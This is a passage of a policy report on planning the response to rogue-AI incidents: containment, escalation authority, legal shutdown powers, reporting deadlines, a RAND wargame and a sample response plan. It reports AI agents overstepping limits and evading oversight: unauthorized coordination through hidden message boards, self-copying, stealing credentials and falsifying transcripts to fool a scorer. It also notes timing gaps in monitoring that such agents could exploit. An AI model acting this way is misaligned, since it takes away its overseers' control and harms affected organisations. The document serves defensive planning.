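OpenAI's process for approving a restart is mostly internal. A group of its safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the repairs, and the company plans to specify who can approve restoring services after future incidents. Both bodies are part of the organisation, though the board committee is separate from management. A developer loses money and research time during a pause, so its claim that the danger has passed would be more credible with outside approval.

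### How Maersk rebuilt its computers

The shipping company Maersk had to restore far more machines after NotPetya, malware that destroyed data on infected computers. On June 27, 2017, the malware spread through Maersk's network to ports, offices and ships in more than 120 countries. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* reports that more than 60,000 PCs were infected.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, as reported in ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. He also said that such a project would normally take at least six months, according to Supply Chain Dive. Maersk operated almost without computers during those ten days, but its shipping volume fell by only 20%.

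Deloitte, which had more than 130 people working on the recovery, says rebuilding all of the company's technology took five weeks. The two figures may differ because essential systems were back after ten days and the rest after five weeks. Both figures come from organisations with an interest in presenting the rebuild as a success.

Maersk expected to lose $200 million to $300 million, mainly from interrupted business, according to Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*. ITPro gives a cost of at least $250 million, or about $5,000 for each server and PC the company reinstalled. Counting only the equipment would therefore have greatly understated the cost of recovery.

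Recovering from a rogue AI would be harder than Maersk's recovery from NotPetya in two ways. First, NotPetya's damage was obvious, and Maersk needed working machines more than proof that nothing was hiding on them. Second, Maersk could get equipment and specialists from elsewhere because most other computers in the world still worked. If 100 companies of its size needed the same help at once, they would require more than 13,000 consultants like Deloitte's and would compete for the same new machines. But the case shows that a large organisation can rebuild within weeks while keeping much of its business going by hand.

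### Buying certainty

If no search is good enough, society could fall back on permanent containment, which Gruetzemacher calls "surefire" but extremely costly. Under the assumptions used earlier, a 2.1% chance of a $2 trillion loss is an expected loss of $42 billion. Cutting the network at $800 million a day would cost more than that in less than eight weeks. If the AI's return would instead cause $500 trillion in losses, the expected loss would be about $10.5 trillion, roughly the cost of 36 years without the network. Permanent containment therefore makes sense only when the possible harm is close to existential.

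Even that may not be guaranteed to work. A copy could keep running on a disconnected machine that had power, and people who badly wanted a connection would build unofficial networks. Each new link would give the copy a chance to spread, and responders would have to enforce the ban for decades.

A permanent restriction is easier to tolerate when it is narrow. OpenAI's move to offline training affects only one activity, and stored web pages partly replace the models' live web access. Governments could similarly ban one dangerous model from cloud services while letting everyone else use the network.

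Replacing the infrastructure has a definite end, and Gruetzemacher expects it to provide nearly complete confidence that the threat is gone. But waiting for the new equipment could cost more than the equipment itself. If a country had to replace 300 million devices at $500 each and could obtain 100 million a year, the devices would cost $150 billion. Keeping the network off for those three years would cost about $876 billion at the same daily rate. The factories making the new devices would also need clean computers before anyone else.

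New equipment doesn't guarantee clean data either. People would want their photographs, medical records and business files back, and an AI could have hidden pieces of its weights among them. Responders would have to check the data, then move it across in simple formats that can't run as programs. It would be cheaper to replace only the machines powerful enough to run the AI and any whose firmware responders can't check, and rebuild the rest. Small copies on ordinary devices could survive this, so it would work better against one large model than against many small ones.

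### What recovery should preserve

Fast restoration can still leave a society worse off. Gruetzemacher argues that a recovery is inadequate if it restores infrastructure but concentrates power or closes off future options. He takes the idea of keeping options open from Predd and colleagues (2026), who write about managing AI in global security. He also wants a recovery to restore democratic government and preserve reliable public knowledge. A society that has lost these may handle the next catastrophe badly.

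The quickest way to restore a country's hospitals, banks and ports might be to let one surviving cloud company run them all. Services could return in a week instead of a month, but the government would then depend on that company, and a fault in its systems could later stop everything at once. Handing the rebuild to another powerful AI could create a similar problem, because responders might be unable to shut that AI down later without losing the restored services.

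Delaying essential services until officials settle who should control the network would kill people, such as patients who need dialysis. Restoring those services first, under temporary contracts and emergency powers that expire on a fixed date, would reduce the conflict between saving lives and settling who has control. Legislatures and courts should also return early so that they can decide whether to extend those powers.

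Gruetzemacher doesn't explain how to measure whether a recovery has preserved future choices. An auditor could check whether another supplier could take over each restored service within a few months, whether elections and courts are operating, and whether public records survived intact. Engineers could test whether operators can still disconnect the restored systems if the AI returns. These checks would not settle every dispute about power, but they would help the public judge the recovery by more than the date the network came back.

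## Response plans: authority, triggers and rehearsal

Every measure, from ending a test run to reconnecting a national network, needs somebody with the authority to order it. A response plan names that person in advance, along with the events that should prompt the order and what happens if nobody answers. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents passing messages through a shared service and still advised that the test didn't need to stop. Under a written rule that unauthorized communication between agents ends the run, they wouldn't have had to judge how serious the messages were.

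In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment. The plan covers what to do with a system that has failed while people find out why, which can take weeks. Gruetzemacher also calls on developers to write their own plans. He argues that without much stronger regulation, only they are likely to stop an adversarial incident while local measures are still enough.

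### What a plan should settle

A good trigger is an event that staff can observe, such as an agent creating an administrator account. If the trigger is that a model seems deceptive, people can argue for hours about whether it has been met. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends that engineers and executives agree on their response before the institute's warning indicators reach critical levels. To use an indicator such as scheming as a trigger, they would first have to translate it into specific events, such as an agent disabling a log.

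A combination of weak signals can also trigger a response. One scan of an internal network might go to an engineer for review, while a scan and a hidden message board in the same week would stop the test. Without such a rule, different teams can each dismiss the one signal they see.

When several organisations are involved, they also need to agree on when an emergency has begun. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) recommends that governments and companies agree in advance how they will decide that an incident is serious enough to activate their joint plan. Otherwise a cloud company might wait for the government to declare an emergency while the government waits for the company's evidence.

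The plan should list security contacts at cloud companies, model-hosting sites, other developers and the national cybersecurity agency. Staff should keep the list on paper and have phones that don't depend on the affected network. Because an AI can imitate a voice, anyone who receives a shutdown order should call back on a number from the list and ask for a code agreed in person.

Customers also need a fallback. Suppose 1,000 companies use a model that its developer has to withdraw, and 20 of them run hospitals or emergency services. An older model that can handle a tenth of the normal traffic may be enough for those 20, but it will fail if all 1,000 switch to it at once. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which customers get priority. It also has to check the older model for the same fault, which is a real risk if both models come from the same weights. Customers that can't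 use another model need staff who can do the work by hand.

### Who may stop what

Gruetzemacher's escalation ladder requires approval from a higher level for each more severe class of measure, so the least severe measures should need no approval. An on-call engineer could end a test, isolate a machine or cancel an agent's credentials, and tell a manager afterwards. Withdrawing a product might need approval from the head of the response, and cutting off a cloud region might need approval from an executive of the cloud company. Only a government should order a public network or power grid to shut down.

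Engineers will use their authority to stop a test only if false alarms don't count against them. Suppose stopping a test costs $50,000, and one alert in 100 is the start of an incident that would cost $20 million. Stopping the test after every alert costs $5 million per 100 alerts, a quarter of the cost of the incident it prevents. But 99 of the 100 stops will look like mistakes, and an engineer whose manager complains about each one will soon learn to wait before stopping a test.

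Each decision-maker also needs deputies. If a decision-maker and two deputies can each approve a measure, and each has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes, calling all three at once reaches at least one of them 99.2% of the time. Calling them one after another could take half an hour. If the paging system itself fails 2% of the time, the chance of reaching someone drops to about 97%, and adding a second way of calling would help more than adding a third deputy.

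The plan needs a default for when nobody answers. Stopping the activity is a sensible default for a test run, because restarting it is easy. Gruetzemacher suggests that Class 2 measures might also need a protocol for proceeding without orders when it is impossible to coordinate with the people who control the infrastructure. That is much riskier, because an AI or a hostile government could then cause a blackout by cutting off communications. An accident that disrupted communications, as the Iberian blackout did, could have the same effect. Giving more officials the authority to decide, in different places and with separate means of communication, would be safer.

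### OpenAI's revised rules

In its August report on the July incident, OpenAI gave itself 30 minutes to notify staff of activity that its monitors flag. If the alert is severe, staff have another 30 minutes to either show that it is false or pause the activity. For the most severe alerts, such as a model breaching a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment.

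The rule about pausing is the most important change because it covers cases where staff are unsure. In June, the test continued while the significance of the agents' behaviour was unclear. Under the new rule, doubt about a severe alert is itself a reason to stop.

Together, the two limits allow an hour to pass after the monitors raise a flag, and longer if the notification is late, since notification within 30 minutes is only a goal. In Palisade Research's tests, an agent took 30 to 60 minutes to copy a model to another machine, so an agent might finish one or two copies before staff had to act. The deadline for pausing applies only if someone classifies the alert as severe.

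In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end tests automatically if the people it paged didn't respond quickly. It was also developing a tool to halt all tests of a given type, or all tests using a given type of agent, across the company. The tool might have shortened the search for running copies in July, but only for work that staff had labelled correctly.

OpenAI also promised a protocol that will define which behaviours staff must escalate and how they should respond at each level of severity. The examples it gave are attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorized coordination between agents or test runs, and circumvention of another company's security controls. The agents seen on June 27 would have met at least the coordination condition. For reinforcement learning, separate thresholds will determine whether a problem requires immediate containment, a fix during training or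 a fix before the next run.

The protocol will also specify who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, contact affected organisations and approve restoration. The August report doesn't name these people or their deputies, so outsiders can't tell whether the authority to stop a run belongs to the on-call engineer or to an executive who may be unavailable.

Other developers have published plans that address some of the same issues but set fewer deadlines. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 commits the company to notifying law enforcement if it learns of an imminent threat such as a loss of control. It also commits xAI to shutting a system down completely if leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, until the company has a more targeted response. The framework does not specify how quickly xAI must act.

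The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised internal procedures for pausing training, responding to a security incident involving model weights, and restricting access to a deployed model in an emergency, along with exercises to test those procedures. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 says the company aims to inform government authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both documents mainly set conditions for developing and releasing models. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is more useful to someone on duty at night, although OpenAI wrote it only after an incident.

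### What RAND and Apollo Research propose

A year before the Hugging Face incident, Somani and colleagues found, among other gaps, that developers' safety frameworks take inconsistent approaches to escalation. They recommend that developers define escalation protocols and regularly train staff to use them, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory. They also want protected channels for employees to disclose risks. These might help when one team notices unauthorized behaviour that the leaders of the response don't know about, as happened at OpenAI in May.

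Somani and colleagues at RAND found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs best indicate one. Developers do most of the testing and monitoring themselves, outsiders validate little of it, and models may behave differently in use than in tests. The team recommends shared criteria for detection, better standardized tests and more exchange of information. Shared criteria would help with ordinary warning signs, but if every developer uses the same test, they could all miss the same problems.

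The team considers firewalls, malware detection and similar tools necessary for containment but possibly insufficient. It recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible measures, and that they and others fund more containment research. It also calls for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. A safety case could help responders by stating which assumptions the system's safety depends on. If one turns out to be false, such as the assumption that agents can't communicate, the case no longer holds and the system should stop.

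Apollo Research's playbook starts with measures that can reduce the danger before an incident. It focuses on where an AI system is deployed, which tools and resources it can use, and what it is allowed to do. A company can limit all three now, without first understanding the model's goals. For example, an agent that books meetings doesn't need to rent servers, and withholding that ability removes one way it could spread.

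Apollo Research expects that society may eventually reach a state of vulnerability, in which misaligned or malfunctioning AI systems could cause a severe loss of control. Its preparedness plan for that period combines threat modelling, deployment policies and emergency response with testing before release, technical controls and monitoring. The aim is to hold off the loss of control indefinitely, which Apollo Research calls "perennial suspension". This is demanding because the safeguards would have to keep working as models changed. A response plan would still be needed in case a safeguard failed.

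Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues, also at RAND, published *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started* (2025). Gruetzemacher describes it as an initial outline that focuses on the institutions and governance a response would require, and considers Apollo Research's plan more specific. Both kinds of preparation are necessary, because a developer can limit an agent's permissions on its own but can't decide which official may disconnect a cloud region.

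### Who can legally order a shutdown

Asking the company to act will usually be quickest, because a developer can stop its own model and a cloud company can suspend a customer. Governments need legal powers when a company refuses or can't be reached, or when the measure would affect the public. Lawmakers in all four jurisdictions below wrote these powers without an escaped AI in mind.

In the United States, no federal statute is designed for shutting down a runaway AI. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of war. A proclaimed national emergency is enough to close radio facilities. Lawyers disagree about how far these powers extend to the internet. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue emergency orders once the president declares a grid security emergency, which can include an electronic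 attack. But those orders are for protecting the grid and restoring its reliability, so using them to cut power to a data center could be challenged.

Federal planning has relied mostly on cooperation. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing incident response procedures in government and industry. Under the plan, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation are to work with industry on standards and response frameworks, according to *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane reports that Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to harden government systems and sets up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

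The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a US think tank, lists incident response as one of three capacities the government needs. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports that 24 experts surveyed for RAND in early 2025 thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years. They rated voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising approaches. The July 2026 incident, which happened after the survey, may have changed some minds. Voluntary standards could produce good plans, but they don't settle who acts when a company refuses.

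The European Union has the most direct power over a model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that doesn't comply. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. They are less useful for experimental models, because the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, but had never released the research model that did most of the damage in July. Member states also retain most of the authority over national power grids and networks.

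The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make broad, temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including through the loss of energy or communications. The need must be urgent, and the regulations lapse after 30 days at most, or earlier if Parliament doesn't approve them. The Communications Act 2003 also allows the government to have the regulator Ofcom suspend a network provider to protect public safety or national security. These powers could cover cutting off a data center, but a minister using them for the first time at short notice would need regulations that lawyers had already drafted.

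China's Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on network communications in particular areas during a major security incident, if the State Council, the country's cabinet, decides on or approves them. Its rules on generative AI also let regulators suspend a service for serious violations. China's National Emergency Response Plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI security among the hazards authorities should prepare for. The plan sends more serious incidents to higher levels of government, as in Gruetzemacher's ladder, but it covers every kind of disaster and leaves detailed procedures to more specialized plans. Including AI usefully establishes that somebody is responsible, but doesn't show that anyone has rehearsed shutting down a cloud region.

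### Reporting deadlines

Several laws require developers to report incidents, though most allow far more time than a response would take.

| Jurisdiction | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
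| EU (AI Act and its Code of Practice) | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| China (cybersecurity reporting rules) | Serious cybersecurity incidents | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other network operators |

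The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay". The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily. Its five-day limit covers cases in which a model copies out its own weights.

California's definition might miss an incident like the one in July. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but nobody was hurt. The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as more than $1 billion in property damage caused by a model evading its developer's control, but the known losses were probably much smaller. A third category covers models that deceive their developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents falsified some transcripts, but apparently to fool an automated scorer, so lawyers could argue either way about whether this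 category applies.

A narrow definition spares regulators thousands of reports about minor faults, but they may not hear about a dangerous pattern until somebody has died. The warnings at OpenAI in May and June involved no injury, yet they could have prevented what followed.

Even a prompt legal report comes too late to guide containment. On July 11, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to their message board less than half an hour after first getting one of its servers to disclose internal data. A plan should therefore require phone calls to the organisations at risk within minutes, before lawyers have settled whether the incident meets a statute's definition. The formal report can follow.

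### Warning other governments

If an AI system copies itself abroad, the country where it started has no legal authority over the machines running those copies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Wasil, Smith and colleagues, examined how the US government could prepare for threats including loss of control, and proposed infrastructure for rapid international communication in an AI emergency.

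The United States and China have since taken a first step. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced on September 25, 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. No AI emergency has tested the channel yet.

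A channel between governments is useful only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments could reduce the risk of an unanswered call by connecting technical duty officers as well as ministers, and by exchanging a practice message every week.

They would also have to agree on what to send. Fingerprints of the model's files, the addresses of affected machines and a description of its behaviour would let the other side search its own networks without receiving the weights. Asking the other side to disconnect a data center is harder, because it may suspect a trick. Independent evidence from a third country could make the request more credible. The government making the request might still hesitate to reveal how it found the machines, since doing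 so could expose its spying.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) divides the writing of a contingency plan into five steps: surveying the threats, setting objectives, developing courses of action, drafting the plan and assessing what could make it fail. Organisations then have to test the plan, train people to use it and keep it up to date. A government can begin with an exercise to find out which decisions its plan needs to cover.

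In a RAND exercise, players advised the president during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times over about two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results on October 22, 2025. Each run took two hours and had 11 to 14 players, who needed no preparation. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33.

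The simulated attack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players learned in the second round that AI agents were responsible. By then the agents were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals because they didn't communicate.

According to Smith and colleagues, the players thought an attack by China would be an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible instead, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks, and they couldn't easily do both. They identified measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised and preparing to neutralize dangerous robots. A plan could authorize these measures in advance, which would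 give investigators time to establish who was responsible.

In the second round, every group wanted to attack the AI agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups also considered international cooperation, including with China, essential and wanted a private channel set up beforehand. The channel announced in September 2026 could serve that purpose.

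The players disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians should help defend the country, perhaps even by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others replied that this could wreck equipment needed for the response and make the damage worse. The two groups that discussed the question agreed that the government would need a clear message, but didn't agree on what it should be. Two groups also worried that building shutdown switches into many connected products could create security and civil rights problems.

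Above all, the players lacked the means to carry out their decisions. They wanted to shut down the most vulnerable systems selectively, but they had no list of those systems and doubted that the government could coordinate with the companies that owned them, some of which would be abroad. The players also lacked a quick way to analyse an AI model, plans for talking to the public, and rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computers. One group realized that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications that every part of its plan relied on.

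These results are better evidence of missing preparations than of what a government would do. The players had two hours and no real responsibility, and most weren't officials. The researchers also made small changes between runs. But the same gaps kept appearing in groups with considerably different experience, from one made up entirely of current and former officials to others dominated by analysts. RAND planned further runs in which players would have better tools or a draft plan to criticize. Comparing those with the first four could show whether a plan improves decisions or just makes people more confident in them.

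### A sample plan

Suppose a fictional developer, Alder, sells a coding agent. One Saturday at 02:00, an instance of the agent uses a stolen payment card to open an account with another cloud company and begins copying an open-weight model there. Alder's plan could assign the decisions like this:

| Time and stage | What responders know | Decision | Who decides | If that person can't be reached |
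|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00, detection | An agent has opened an outside account | Stop the instance, freeze its memory and block its outbound access | On-call engineer, without approval | The system stops it automatically at 02:10 |
| 02:30, incident confirmation | The copy is running and has contacted two more cloud companies | Declare a suspected loss of control and phone those companies | Head of security | Either of two deputies |
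| 02:45, containment | Other instances show the same behaviour | Withdraw the agent from customers and move hospitals to an older, tested model | Head of the response | Chief executive or the engineering director |
| 03:00, containment elsewhere | Twelve machines at two companies hold copies | Freeze the accounts and disconnect the machines | Each cloud company's duty manager | A deputy with the same authority |
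| 05:00, wider containment | One provider abroad hasn't answered, and copies are spreading from it | Ask its government to act, and block traffic from the provider | Head of the national cybersecurity agency for the request; the responsible minister for the block | Named deputies in both offices |
| Day 3, neutralization | Responders have listed the copies, accounts and stolen keys | Remove them all together | Head of the response, with each company approving work on its own machines | The head of security |
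| Day 10, clearance check | Two separate searches have found nothing more | Certify that the threat is gone, or order another search | Independent reviewer | A second reviewer appointed beforehand |
| From day 11, recovery | Monitoring is clean | Restore services in stages | Whoever ordered each restriction | That person's deputy, but never automatically |

At 02:00 the engineer can stop the one instance without knowing whether the agent is misaligned, has misunderstood its instructions or is working for a thief, because stopping it does little harm in any of these cases. By 02:45 the decision affects thousands of customers, and a more senior person makes it with better evidence.

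Two conditions would change the order of these steps. If the first alert showed that the agent had already copied itself to several companies, the engineer would call the head of security and the cloud companies immediately, without waiting for Alder's investigation. If copies were appearing faster than companies could freeze accounts, the minister would compare the expected harm from a wider network cut with the expected harm from waiting. Alder can't make that decision, but it can tell the minister how many copies there are and how quickly they are multiplying, which are the two numbers the minister would need most.

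The minister's part also depends on preparation that Alder can't do. Before the incident, government lawyers would have to identify a legal power that allows the block and draft the order. Network companies would have to test whether they can block one provider without cutting off unrelated customers.

Alder should rehearse the plan with something going wrong. In one drill, the head of the response might be on a plane. In another, the company's chat system might be unavailable, or a caller with the chief executive's voice might order staff to restart the agent. The organisers should record the minutes between the first alert and the actual stop, because people often remember responding faster than they did. A few good results don't prove much, because a team that misses its deadline in one drill out of four, on average, still has about a 6% chance of meeting it ten times in a row.
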